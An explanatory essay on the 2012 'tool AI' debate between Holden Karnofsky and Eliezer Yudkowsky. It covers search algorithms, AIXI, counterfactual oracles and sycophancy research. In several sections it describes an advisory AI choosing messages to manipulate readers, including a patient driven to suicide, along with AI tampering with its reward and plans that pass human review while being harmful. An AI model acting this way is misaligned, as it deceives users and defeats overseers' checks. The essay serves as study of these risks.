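# Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'" and the Singularity Institute's 2012 Responses

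## Karnofsky's proposal and the institute's replies

*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* is an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in June 2012 on LessWrong, a discussion forum he had founded. In it he answers one objection from Holden Karnofsky's much longer critique of the Singularity Institute, the small research charity Yudkowsky worked for, which studied the dangers of advanced AI and later took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Karnofsky was co-founder and co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities and recommends a few to donors. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer way to build a very capable AI, as a system that would work out plans and show them to people but have no part that carried them out. He called such a system a tool. Yudkowsky replied that a tool would be harder to make safe than it sounded, and that judging the idea required the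 kind of specialist the institute wanted to hire.

Yudkowsky was an AI theorist who worked on Friendly AI, the institute's term both for advanced AI whose effects are good for people and for research on how to build it. He had argued publicly about the future of AI for years, notably in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which the institute later published as a book. Luke Muehlhauser was the institute's executive director and, according to the Computer History Museum's short biography *Luke Muehlhauser*, also wrote on technological forecasting and the science of rationality. Karnofsky had come to charity evaluation from a hedge fund.

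### Why a charity evaluation turned on AI design

In a June 2010 blog post, GiveWell (2010) called the risks and upsides of AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed the subject off, but did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. The institute also fell outside GiveWell's scope at the time, which covered areas such as international aid. GiveWell Labs, a newer programme open to any cause, removed that barrier, and people kept asking for an evaluation. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend the charity. He wrote that the arguments were his alone, though the decision was GiveWell's.

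An evaluator can often judge a charity by whether it repeats something that has worked before, but the institute was attempting something new. Karnofsky rejected the argument, made by many supporters, that the stakes are so high that even a tiny chance of success justifies a donation, and he noted that the most prominent people at the institute rejected it too. That left the content of the research. The institute had a case if a theory of Friendly AI would make future systems safer. But if a safer design existed that needed no such theory, donations would accomplish little, and they might do harm by encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind. Karnofsky believed they would do harm, so the decision about where to donate came to depend on how programmers would structure software that nobody had yet written.

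Karnofsky raised three objections. Objection 1 was that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to solve problems across all or most fields, would be extraordinarily dangerous even if its makers had set it to maximise a utility function they believed to be Friendly. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome so that outcomes can be ranked. He put the chance of a terrible outcome from such an AGI above 90%. Objection 2 was that the institute neglected the distinction between tools and agents. Objection 3 was that the institute's picture of the future depended on many specific things all being true, so its idea of Friendliness would probably be irrelevant to the AI people actually built. Critics had raised other doubts about the institute, but Karnofsky wrote that he would find its case strong if those were the only ones.

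The rest of the post criticised the organisation for having few achievements and few impressive endorsements, and for having staff who, in Karnofsky's view, thought themselves unusually rational without much evidence. Muehlhauser read a draft and accepted much of this. He commented that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or were mistakes that the institute had never answered in clear writing, and he put the passage on tool AI in the second group.

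### Displaying a plan and carrying it out

Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which compares possible routes, scores each one for things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best on a map. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. Karnofsky allowed that an observer could fit a utility function to the program's behaviour, as to any behaviour, but argued that no such function drives it. The program is not trying to raise any quantity in the world, so it has no reason to trick anyone into taking the route it ranks first.

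Karnofsky described agents and tools as generally working in two steps. Both first calculate which action A would score highest on some measure P, given a body of data D. An agent then performs A, while a tool describes A in a form the user can follow, along with its likely intermediate results and other actions that also scored well. Programmers can choose either second step wherever they can separate it from the calculation, and Karnofsky held that most or all modern software allows this. Watson, the IBM system that had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily list its top candidate answers with a score beside each. Karnofsky had written out the idea in a few lines of pseudocode in 2011.

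Karnofsky's claim about safety rests on the step in which the program describes its calculation. He argued that neither the calculation nor the description is an instruction to maximise a parameter, and that saying such a program "wants" something is a category error. He thought it might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but saw no reason to expect it to deceive. His main evidence was existing software. He had an intuition that the same two steps would be separable in an AGI, but was not highly confident of it.

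If Karnofsky was right, people could inspect the system's reasoning and predictions without fear that it was misleading them. They could test a utility function on it before anyone put that function into an agent. They could also ask it for help with Friendly AI, and its answers might make all earlier theory obsolete.

Karnofsky had already heard three replies to this in conversation. Another LessWrong user reprinted his answers to them in full, for separate discussion, in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012).

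Some people had told Karnofsky that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this process must end in an agent. He doubted both claims. He thought programmers could run a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement and stop with a better tool, and that software able to improve itself in the relevant way would probably already be powerful enough to be very useful.

Others worried that a system that scores options may need to act to collect data. Karnofsky's tool takes its data as given. If more data would help, it displays a proposal for getting some, and people can review these proposals less closely, one area at a time, as they see them work.

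The last reply was that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before rivals did. Karnofsky did not concede this, but argued that even if true, it was no reason to favour the institute's research. In his view, a programmer reckless enough to release an untested agent would hardly slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the right response would be security measures.

Karnofsky called a tool "safer", but he still agreed that a general one would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). He said this in a published exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the institute. He was worried about a greedy or malicious owner, and expected the system to be safe with a well-meaning owner who accepted checks from other people.

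He also complained that the institute had published practically nothing on the subject. The papers people referred him to assumed that an AGI would be an agent, and one, by Stephen Omohundro, included acting in the world to achieve goals in its definition of AI. The closest thing he found was *Dreams of Friendliness*, an older essay in which Yudkowsky argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found the argument vague and thought it did not address his comparison with ordinary software.

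### Tool, agent, oracle and narrow AI

Suppose someone types in the request "find a cure for this disease".

| System | Definition | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Software that handles one kind of problem | Very little, until a scientist turns part of the request into the one problem the software handles, such as predicting a protein's shape |
| Agent AI | A system that chooses actions to serve a goal and carries them out itself | It settles on a treatment, then orders the chemicals, arranges the trials and has the drug made |
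| Oracle AI | A system whose purpose is to answer questions | It names a treatment; on one common account, a goal of answering well guides its search |
| Tool AI | Karnofsky's term for a system that works out information or plans and displays them | It lists possible treatments with scores, steps and expected side effects, and doctors decide what to do |

"Narrow" describes the range of problems a system can handle, while "tool" and "agent" describe whether it only presents its results to a user or acts on them itself. The two distinctions are independent. Google Maps is a narrow tool, and a program that trades shares on its own is a narrow agent. Nearly all of Karnofsky's examples were narrow, so a reader could easily conclude that he was recommending narrow AI.

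Karnofsky's exchange with Tallinn shows that he did not mean a necessarily narrow system. In late May 2011 he wrote that his "Google Maps AGI" might be able to "cure every disease" and yet be unable to improve its own method of prediction. Tallinn inferred that the system must in effect be narrow, with programming among the things it could not do. Karnofsky answered on 15 June that he did not think of it as necessarily narrow. He argued that evolution had shaped human prediction by trial and error over millions of years, and that even a much greater intelligence might find no quick way to improve it. He added that if the system could usefully rewrite itself, its owners could still decline to let it. Tallinn accepted the correction on 21 June and from then on took the proposal to be a system that outperforms the best human teams at every intellectual task, including programming.

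Whether a tool differs from an oracle was harder to settle. Karnofsky's 2012 critique said it does. He had seen "oracle" used in two senses: a hostile AI that people keep locked in a box and question, and an AI with a carefully designed utility function that makes it want to be helpful. He wrote that a tool is neither, because it doesn't want anything. Some LessWrong commenters replied that "oracle" had usually meant an AI with the goal of answering questions, and that the locked box was a separate idea. Others thought he had described something new. One of them, commenting on the reprinted objection, compared the tool to a decision procedure without a utility function, where the user supplies the values each time and gets back a recommendation.

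A year earlier Karnofsky had been less particular about what to call his idea. On the phone he introduced it as "what some call 'Oracle AI'", and on 26 May 2011 he told Tallinn that he thought of it as a form of oracle. Tallinn suspected that it was either a narrow AI, safe only because it was weak in some crucial respect, or "an oracle in disguise". Yudkowsky also classed it as an oracle. Much of this disagreement is about vocabulary. Karnofsky's important claim, which he made under both names, is that a system can search for excellent plans and explain them without having any goal that its explanations serve.

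### The exchange of 2011 and 2012

Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone on 10 May 2011 and then exchanged emails from 12 May to 24 June. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call and doubted that the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply to whatever actually happened. By the end, Karnofsky and Tallinn had narrowed their dispute to how likely the first AGI was to be a tool and stay one. Tallinn put the chance below 10%, and probably below 1%.

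The critique appeared on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. Karnofsky wrote that he could not promise to read every comment but would read up to 50,000 words of reply endorsed by the institute's executive director or a majority of its board. The limit gave the institute a reason to choose its best material.

Yudkowsky's essay followed in June, no later than the 20th, with contributions from Muehlhauser and the researcher Carl Shulman. Muehlhauser's point-by-point reply to the critique is dated 10 July. He designated three texts as the authorised response: that reply, Yudkowsky's essay, and his own comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which described changes in how the organisation was run. Together they came to 13,940 words, a little over a quarter of what Karnofsky had offered to read.

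Karnofsky replied in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, restating his proposal in terms of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent. The two debated whether the restatement helped. On 1 August Karnofsky posted a summary of the tool dispute under the essay and a broader answer under Muehlhauser's post. In September he added a note to his critique saying that the replies and his responses to them had been posted.

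In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* Yudkowsky renamed the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", an AI that outputs plans and does not rewrite itself. He made four points about it:

1. Building a planning oracle would take mostly the same insights and skills as building a Friendly agent.
2. A planning oracle has hidden dangers of its own, which come into view when someone tries to replace the English description with mathematics.
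3. The idea is not so obviously the right one that the institute was negligent in failing to discuss it.
4. The world needs full-time specialists in Friendly AI, among other things to judge whether a design like this one is safe.

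## Why a system that only advises still has to choose

Yudkowsky argues that a planning oracle has hidden dangers. A system that recommends a plan has to select it from many candidates, and because it cannot examine them all, its search method helps determine which one it recommends. The recommendation then affects the world through whoever reads it, and a system that predicts people well can predict that effect too. If the score it maximises depends on that effect, the search will favour answers whose effect on the reader raises the score. Somebody would still have to specify the right score, even if the system were told only to advise.

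### A loop that ranks and reports

Karnofsky's first sketch of the idea made no choices. On 13 May 2011, in the emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, he pictured a program of two lines. It predicts what some hypothetical action would lead to, and it prints the prediction. The user has to think up the action. Five days later he sent Tallinn a fuller version, the "Google Maps AGI". In simplified form:

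```
score = build_utility_function(request)
best = nothing yet
for each action on the list:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if score(outcome) beats the best score so far:
        best = action
report(best)
```

The first line turns the request into a utility function. Karnofsky assumed that this part would understand what a speaker wants about as well as a person does. The loop goes through a fixed list of actions. For each one, it predicts the outcome from a fixed body of data too large for any person to process, using something like human prediction on better hardware. It scores the outcome and keeps the action if the score is the highest so far. The last line displays the highest-scoring action in an interface like a route map, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

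Suppose the list holds three actions whose predicted outcomes score 40, 75 and 60. The loop keeps the first, replaces it with the second and discards the third. The program has now picked one action by comparing predicted consequences, as an agent would before acting, though it has done nothing outside the computer. Karnofsky's 2012 version would also show other high-scoring options. That leaves the whole choice to the user when there are three actions, but when there are a trillion, the user chooses from a shortlist that the program drew up.

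Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function would need abilities beyond those of existing people and computers. When he asked Tallinn which part worried him, Tallinn named that function. Tallinn had already suggested that an oracle might have an implicit goal, such as maximising the probability that its answer is true, and that almost every AI system contains sub-functions that explicitly maximise something. Karnofsky replied that people connected with the institute had often made this argument to him, but it had never made sense to him except for a program that rewrites its own code or collects its own data.

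### How the search method shapes the advice

No real planner can run Karnofsky's loop over every possible action. A plan of 20 steps with ten options at each step has 10²⁰ versions, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 3,000 years. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that Google Maps does not check every route either. He wrote that if he were designing it, he would start with A* ("A star"), a textbook search method, and switch to a faster variant, weighted A*, if that proved too slow.

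A* keeps a list of partly explored routes and gives each a score f = g + h, where g is the time taken so far and h is an estimate of the time remaining. It always extends the route with the lowest f. If h never overestimates, the first complete route to reach the top of the list is the fastest one. Weighted A* uses f = g + w × h, with w greater than 1, which favors places that look close to the destination. The search usually finishes sooner, but the route it returns may take up to w times as long as the fastest one.

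Take a drive where the best route lasts 60 minutes and w is 1.5, so that the guarantee is 90 minutes. The search has reached two junctions:

| Route | Minutes so far (g) | Estimated minutes left (h) | A* score | Weighted score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 48 | 58 | 82 | 60 |
| Coast road | 45 | 20 | 65 | 75 | 70 |

A* extends the motorway route, reaches the destination at 60 minutes and stops, because 60 is below the coast road's score of 65. Weighted A* extends the coast road, reaches the destination at 70 minutes and stops, because 70 is below the motorway's score of 82. Both programs have the same map, estimates and goal, but they give different advice. The guarantee allows any route of up to 90 minutes, and nothing the driver said determines which of the two routes to recommend.

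A ten-minute difference in a drive hardly matters, but Yudkowsky was concerned with general questions, where candidate plans differ in countless ways that a score may miss, and where the result depends partly on "what sort of answer the AI finds easy to invent". So someone who knows the system's goal still doesn't know what kind of plan to expect from it. This doesn't by itself make the advice harmful, since a second-best plan is usually only slightly worse.

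Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution, but there is no simple way to measure how far a scrambled cube is from being solved. He wrote that it took 15 years to prove that some position needs 20 moves and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves any position in 20, and that the true minimum for every position could not yet be found.

His dates are right. Michael Reid proved in 1995 that one position needs 20 moves. In July 2010 Tomas Rokicki, Herbert Kociemba, Morley Davidson and John Dethridge completed a proof that no position needs more, using about 35 years of processor time donated by Google. But his remark about the true minimum is misleading. Korf (1997), in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, described a program that finds a shortest solution to an individual scramble, even though nobody has tabulated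 all 43 quintillion positions. It uses a relative of A* with very good estimates of the remaining distance. So a program can sometimes find the best answer, at least for a puzzle with a few exact rules.

Yudkowsky also used the cube to argue against Karnofsky's guess that developers would copy the human method of prediction and run it on better hardware. An unaided brain does not find 20-move solutions, so people found them by working out the puzzle's structure and writing programs that search differently from a brain. He concluded that an oracle that could improve on humanity's best solutions would have to do original computer science and write its own code. One commenter thought this deserved more emphasis, because a system that invents programs and runs internal experiments seems much more effective and much riskier than a chess program with a fixed search.

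Later work suggests that the conclusion was too strong, at least for the cube. Agostinelli, McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues (2019), in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search*, trained a neural network to estimate the distance to the solved cube and used that estimate in a form of weighted A* search. The program did no computer science of its own because its designers had already done it. It solved every test cube and found a shortest solution for 60.3% of them. For the rest, it returned a longer solution than necessary, the kind of approximation Yudkowsky had described.

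### Scoring an answer by its effect on the reader

Yudkowsky counted four unexplained components in the pseudocode. One understands what the user wants, one models the world, one finds good plans without trying every possible plan, and one explains the chosen plan to the user. He called them "magical", meaning only that nobody had said how they would work.

Most of Yudkowsky's argument about danger comes from having the system explain its plans, though this looks like the easy part. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, could justify a move only with a tree of billions of possible continuations. A user who is tired of trusting answers they can't check may ask for plans that people can understand. The system's score for each plan then has to cover what goes on in the user's head, and Yudkowsky thought that other things would then start to go wrong.

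Yudkowsky simplified an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that there is none, that the patient will soon die, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true.

A squared-error penalty rewards honest forecasts only when the forecast cannot change the outcome. Suppose the system uses this penalty to score answers by how closely the patient's beliefs match what happens. An honest answer might be that a treatment works 70% of the time. If the patient believes this, the penalty averages 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The answer that drives the patient to suicide has a penalty close to zero, because the patient makes it true.

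Scoring the outcome instead removes the reward for accuracy. If hearing about a small risk would make the patient refuse a good treatment, an answer that hides the risk scores higher than an honest one. The patient is deceived even if the outcome is good, and "good" means whatever the system defines it to mean. If the score is the patient's happiness, the search favours answers that persuade the patient to take drugs.

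Yudkowsky did not say that any of these failures was certain. Combining the three scores might work better than using any one alone, but somebody would have to decide how much deception to accept in exchange for a recovery and express that mathematically.

The example does not quite fit Karnofsky's program, however. His loop compares things the patient could do, such as taking a drug or having an operation, and predicts what each would lead to. "You will soon die" is a message, so it would not be on the list. The program could choose it only if it compared messages by their effects. Yudkowsky therefore also has to claim that nobody can explain a very clever plan well without comparing messages in this way, and the best replies to him try to avoid that comparison.

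### Narrow tools and fixed displays

Vaniver, commenting under *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, thought that Yudkowsky was still talking about agents. To Vaniver, a tool was a decision support system, which handles one narrow domain that its programmers understand, such as a road network or the shelves of a shop. Such a program has no model of its reader, so it cannot choose answers for their effect on the reader. Vaniver denied that a useful adviser has to predict people, and this seems correct for programs of this kind, such as a route planner that uses weighted A*.

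Another commenter, thomblake, objected that Karnofsky had proposed a general system, and that proposing narrow AI was pointless when the world already had plenty of it. Vaniver replied that many narrow tools could cover more ground, with one more tool to decide which of them to call and another to select which answers to show. But those last two tools would be making the system's choices, and they would need broad knowledge.

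Vaniver also described a harder case for narrow tools, a program that advises schoolchildren on careers. If every child uses it, it cannot recommend medicine to all of them, because doctors' pay would fall. It has to choose which children to steer toward medicine, so even this tool needs a score that accounts for the effects of its advice on the world.

Karnofsky replied that the display need not pursue any goal. When he restated his proposal in terms of AIXI, he specified that a fixed algorithm, "not driven by a utility function", would print the plan and answer questions about it. Nick_Beckstead, another commenter, likewise held that a system that chose its output to serve a goal would be an agent even if it were connected only to a monitor. With a fixed display, the suicide could not happen the way Viliam_Bur described, because no part of the program would be comparing messages.

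Yudkowsky accepted that somebody might build this, but expected it to be hard at the very least. He doubted that a fixed routine could put a superhuman planner's output into words without reasoning about which statements people would understand or misunderstand. He added that his own writing felt deliberate, and that human speech might depend on reasoning about consequences even though talking doesn't feel like having a utility function.

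According to a further comment, route planners are a misleading example because their programmers worked out in advance that a line on a map is a good way to show a route. A general planner would have to work out a suitable display for each new kind of answer, and somebody would have to define "suitable" for it. If they defined it badly, the planner could end up searching for whatever display gets its plan accepted. This seems to be the strongest point on Yudkowsky's side, but it shows only that a fixed display will explain unfamiliar plans badly, which people could accept in exchange for safety.

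### Scoring an answer as if nobody will read it

Some commenters looked for a way to let the system choose its words without rewarding it for influencing the reader. One proposed forbidding self-fulfilling prophecies, which would stop the system from basing a suggestion on predictions that depend on that suggestion. Another answered that this would also forbid useful advice, because a good plan is a prophecy of a good outcome that comes true because somebody follows the plan.

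In a more careful version, the system would plan in an altered model of the world, where an imaginary user does whatever it recommends. It would gain nothing from persuasion there, because the imaginary user always complies. It would then show the real user the instructions it had given the imaginary one. Yudkowsky called this ingenious "in a certain sense" but asked how the system would report the actions, and whether it would also report its reasons. He also asked whether anyone would check for systematic differences between what happens in the altered model and what happens in the true one. He wrote that this last problem was enough to stop him from ever trying to build it literally.

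Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested in the same thread that designers might adjust a system's utility function to make it indifferent to whether the user reads its output. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) developed this idea into the "counterfactual oracle" in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*.

Suppose someone asks the oracle what a share will cost next week. On a small, random fraction of occasions, a machine erases the answer before anyone sees it, waits a week and scores it against the real price. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle gets a fixed score. The answer affects the score only when nobody reads it, so the oracle has no incentive to choose an answer for its effect on a reader.

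With this approach, the score doesn't have to depend on the reader. It works for forecasts, provided the oracle optimizes only its score for the current question. It works less well for plans. When the machine erases a treatment plan, no patient follows it, so the patient's health can't show how good the plan was. One way around this is to ask the oracle what a team of doctors would write after a year's work, and to commission that work only when the machine erases the answer. The advice is then limited to what the doctors could have found for themselves.

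Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues (2025) revived the idea of an AI without goals in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One is a world model that generates theories to explain data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Once the theories, data and question are fixed, the laws of probability allow only one correct probability for each answer. A system that had learned to give that probability could not choose a different one because of the effects it would have.

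Bengio and colleagues propose a design that would answer questions without choosing between answers. In that respect it resembles Karnofsky's two-line program of 13 May 2011, and it has the same limitation, which is that people who want a plan must get candidates from somewhere. A program that runs through the candidates and keeps the most promising one is Karnofsky's loop again. Bengio and colleagues suggest other uses, such as helping scientists with research and blocking an AI agent's action when the estimated risk of harm is too high. A trained network would only approximate the correct probabilities, so the safety of the design depends on its errors not being biased in a dangerous direction.

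### What language models add

Developers have since built systems that understand most requests without a hand-written utility function. Asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, a current chatbot will normally discuss options such as generic drugs and clinics, rather than propose the patient's death. A commenter on *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* expected this, arguing that a program able to distinguish "cure cancer" from the curing time of epoxy must already be choosing the least objectionable reading of a phrase, so it would not read the request as permission to kill everyone. Karnofsky's assumption of human-level ability at understanding the user now looks more reasonable than it did in 2012.

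Even when a system understands a request, its training may not reward the right answer. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so readers' reactions shape how the systems explain things, unlike the fixed display that Karnofsky had in mind. One result is flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model too eager to please. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

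*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from 11 leading models with advice from people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. It also reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, in one of which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Flattering answers left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated those answers as higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

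The ratings bear most directly on Yudkowsky's argument. If people prefer answers that mislead them about themselves, training on their preferences will produce such answers without anyone intending it, much as he said would happen with a score based on the user's happiness. But the experiments do not show a model working out during a conversation which sentence will sway the user, as the system in the disease example does. Developers also do not have to train on approval. They can reward a model for code that passes its tests or for a proof that a computer can check, and flattering the user does not improve those scores.

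## Whether people could check the plans, and would go on checking

A system that only displays plans is safer than an agent if people can understand a plan well enough to reject a bad one, and if they keep checking plans. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued about the first condition in the comments under *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Karnofsky wanted a more precise example than Google Maps, and chose AIXI because Yudkowsky had praised its inventor, Marcus Hutter, for specifying it in unambiguous mathematics.

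### What AIXI calculates

AIXI is what starship006, in *An Introduction to AIXI*, calls a toy model of intelligence: it defines the goal of maximising reward and leaves out how a real mind would manage it. At each step k, AIXI outputs an action a_k and receives an observation o_k and a reward r_k, which is a number. The last step is m. In a common notation, the rule for choosing the next action is:

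```
a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

where q ranges over programs with U(q, a_1 … a_m) = o_1 r_1 … o_m r_m
```

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might describe the world, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and U is the computer that runs it. A program counts only if, given AIXI's actions as input, it outputs exactly the observations and rewards received so far, followed by the possible future under consideration. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so shorter programs count for more. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end. The alternating "max" and "Σ" signs mean that AIXI averages over what it might observe at each step and assumes it will then take the best action available.

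Suppose one step remains and only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, or 80% of the total. It predicts a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever and 0 for the right, while the longer one predicts the reverse. The left lever has an expected reward of 0.8 and the right 0.2, so AIXI pulls the left. The full calculation covers infinitely many programs, some of which never finish running, so no computer can do it.

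### Karnofsky's four steps

Karnofsky asked his readers to imagine an approximation of AIXI efficient enough to count as a powerful AGI. He would use it like this:

1. Write a program that computes the best policy (a complete rule for what to do after every possible observation) and prints it in readable form. The program also answers questions about what the policy would affect. It contains nothing that could carry the policy out.
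2. Run the program and examine the output. If the policy looks destructive, change something, such as the utility the program maximises, until the policy looks safe and desirable.
3. Carry out the policy by some means other than the AI.
4. Repeat until the system reliably produces good policies, and then consider automating more of the work.

He claimed that this would be better than developing a theory of Friendliness before anyone had a working AGI, because developers could learn from experiments. He asked Yudkowsky where they disagreed.

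The second step depends on reviewers noticing what is wrong. One commenter thought that a system whose policy people could understand would not be smart enough to be dangerous. Another objected that simple policies can be dangerous too, and a third replied that people would then see the danger and refuse. Reviewers could still approve a harmful policy that looks safe, and repeated attempts make this more likely. If reviewers catch 95% of harmful policies, and the first 20 versions of the program all produce harmful ones, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Developers would learn something from each rejection, so the actual chance might be lower. But adjusting a program until reviewers approve its output also selects for output that looks safe, whether or not it is.

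### Three objections to the printout

Yudkowsky thought the procedure failed at its first step. AIXI's reward is one of its own inputs. Designers can change the formula to score any other pattern in those inputs, but not a fact about the outside world. If they want a healthy patient, for example, they can score a camera image of one, but a policy of holding a photograph of a healthy patient in front of the camera would score just as well.

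He called this an unsolved problem even given a very simple world and unlimited computing power. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. Nobody knew how to specify an agent that would try to make gliders without telling it in advance what its world was made of. A commenter replied that designers who know the laws of the grid, or can list the possible laws, could define gliders in those terms. The commenter conceded that a problem remains if the designers know only what it is like to see a glider, because an AI can influence what people see.

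Yudkowsky's second objection was that nobody could read AIXI's model of the world. AIXI's prediction is a weighted sum over all programs that produce the right sequence of inputs. One program might represent the world as atoms, another as quantum fields, and another in some way no person has thought of. The plan itself is a list of raw output signals.

The third objection, which applies to any adviser, is that a reviewer can ask sensible questions, get true answers and still approve a disastrous plan. Every action has far too many effects to list, and the reviewer wants to hear about the ones that matter to people. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A system that doesn't know music is valuable might not mention the difference. It might also offer to free up a lot of computer storage without saying that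 it would do so by overwriting everyone's music. If its designers tell it to report all changes to files, they have to decide whether that includes the system's own internal files.

### Reference class tennis

Karnofsky answered that he had chosen AIXI for its precision and did not think it a promising design. He accepted that the problems sounded very hard in the abstract, but said that ordinary software developers routinely solve them. His example was Google Maps, which also has limited inputs. He could make no sense of a dump of its calculations, but it makes good predictions about real roads, and its map shows him the reasoning well enough. Developers achieved this by building interfaces, looking at results and trying again, without first proving anything, and he asked why AGI should be different.

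The comparison works better against the first two objections than against the third, because the designers of a general planner, unlike those of a route planner, could not decide in advance which effects to display.

Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is nowhere near as complex as a human brain. He suggested trying to find out why the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict people's film ratings, made a particular recommendation. He described the entry as a blend of 107 algorithms. He also said that making normal programs gradually more general does not lead to AI, and that experienced programmers know this is a dead end.

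Yudkowsky objected more broadly to arguing from analogy, which he called "reference class tennis", because everyone has a favourite class of past events to compare AI with, and each comparison leads to a different forecast. The economist Robin Hanson compared AI to the farming and industrial revolutions, the inventor Ray Kurzweil to technologies that improve at a steady exponential rate, and Karnofsky to software that gives advice. Yudkowsky preferred to take a specific design and work out what it would do.

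A commenter objected that this label lets a debater dismiss any evidence from similar cases. Yudkowsky replied with three marks of the game: there are many classes to choose from, the new thing differs from their members more than the members differ from one another, and the player uses the analogy to end the discussion. He found only slight traces of the third in Karnofsky's writing. Karnofsky had guessed that the Netflix teams had good interfaces for understanding their own algorithms, but he had also asked for counterexamples, including existing software where experiment had failed and proof in advance had worked.

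Another commenter offered cryptographic libraries and the Space Shuttle's navigation software, which are fair examples of software that needs great care before anyone relies on it. But a further reply listed ways a cipher with a thoroughly checked proof can still leak its keys, for instance through how long a processor takes or how much heat it gives off. The proof describes an ideal machine, and only tests on a real machine reveal how it differs from the ideal. The cipher example therefore supports both Yudkowsky's case for specialists and Karnofsky's case for experiments.

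Yudkowsky did not think readable AI was impossible. His own plans called for keeping parts of the system understandable to its programmers, though he expected this to be perhaps 30% of the total difficulty and thought the plans might fail there.

### Could people inspect AIXI after all?

A later commenter thought Karnofsky had conceded too much, and argued that people can read the programs behind AIXI's predictions, even very compressed ones. They could also sample the futures AIXI expects. If its inputs included all of Wikipedia, it could produce likely future editions, which would describe many of a policy's effects in plain language. AIXItl, a version that limits the programs' length and running time, would be easier still to check, because each output comes from a single program with a proof that justifies its estimate of the reward.

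This is a good answer to the claim that AIXI's models have no readable form. It is a weaker answer to the problem of the photograph in front of the camera, because a future Wikipedia would contain only what its editors notice and write down. A policy that misled the editors would produce a reassuring edition. Someone who replied to the comment also asked how the system would choose what to print without a utility function, and whether it would treat the printing as an action with effects of its own.

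Karnofsky's choice of AIXI also relied on an account that Hutter disputes. Yudkowsky had written that Hutter realised, after talking with people from the institute, that an AIXI would murder the people operating it and take over the button that delivers its reward. A commenter wrote to Hutter, who replied that he had never said this and that these were mainly open questions. Yudkowsky suggested that Hutter had changed his mind and forgotten, but acknowledged that his own memory might be wrong. Carl Shulman recalled overhearing a similar conversation, but with another AI researcher, Jürgen Schmidhuber.

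Nobody produced a record. Hutter does warn in his book that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. He adds that AIXI might tamper with its reward signal directly, but would probably resist doing so when this did not help its long-term survival. So Hutter had published the general worry, but not the firm conclusion that Yudkowsky attributed to him. Yudkowsky's first objection does not depend on the anecdote, because anyone can see from the formula that the reward is an input.

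### Software that acts without asking

Being able to read an AI's plans protects people only if they keep reading them. Karnofsky had told Tallinn that AI would naturally develop as software that makes suggestions, because most software does. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, factory robots move their own arms, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people notice the programs that involve them and overlook the rest. In his view, developers usually leave people out because human advice costs too much or adds too little, and the exceptions are mostly tasks that machines can't yet do alone.

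Nick_Beckstead doubted that these examples pointed to dangerous agents. He said the owner of a self-driving car would choose the destination and accept a route, and the car would then follow narrow rules. He added that if an AGI had trouble producing plans that people liked, human judgement would be worth its drawbacks. Another commenter insisted that robots and trading programs are clearly agents, because they act on the world without a person approving each decision.

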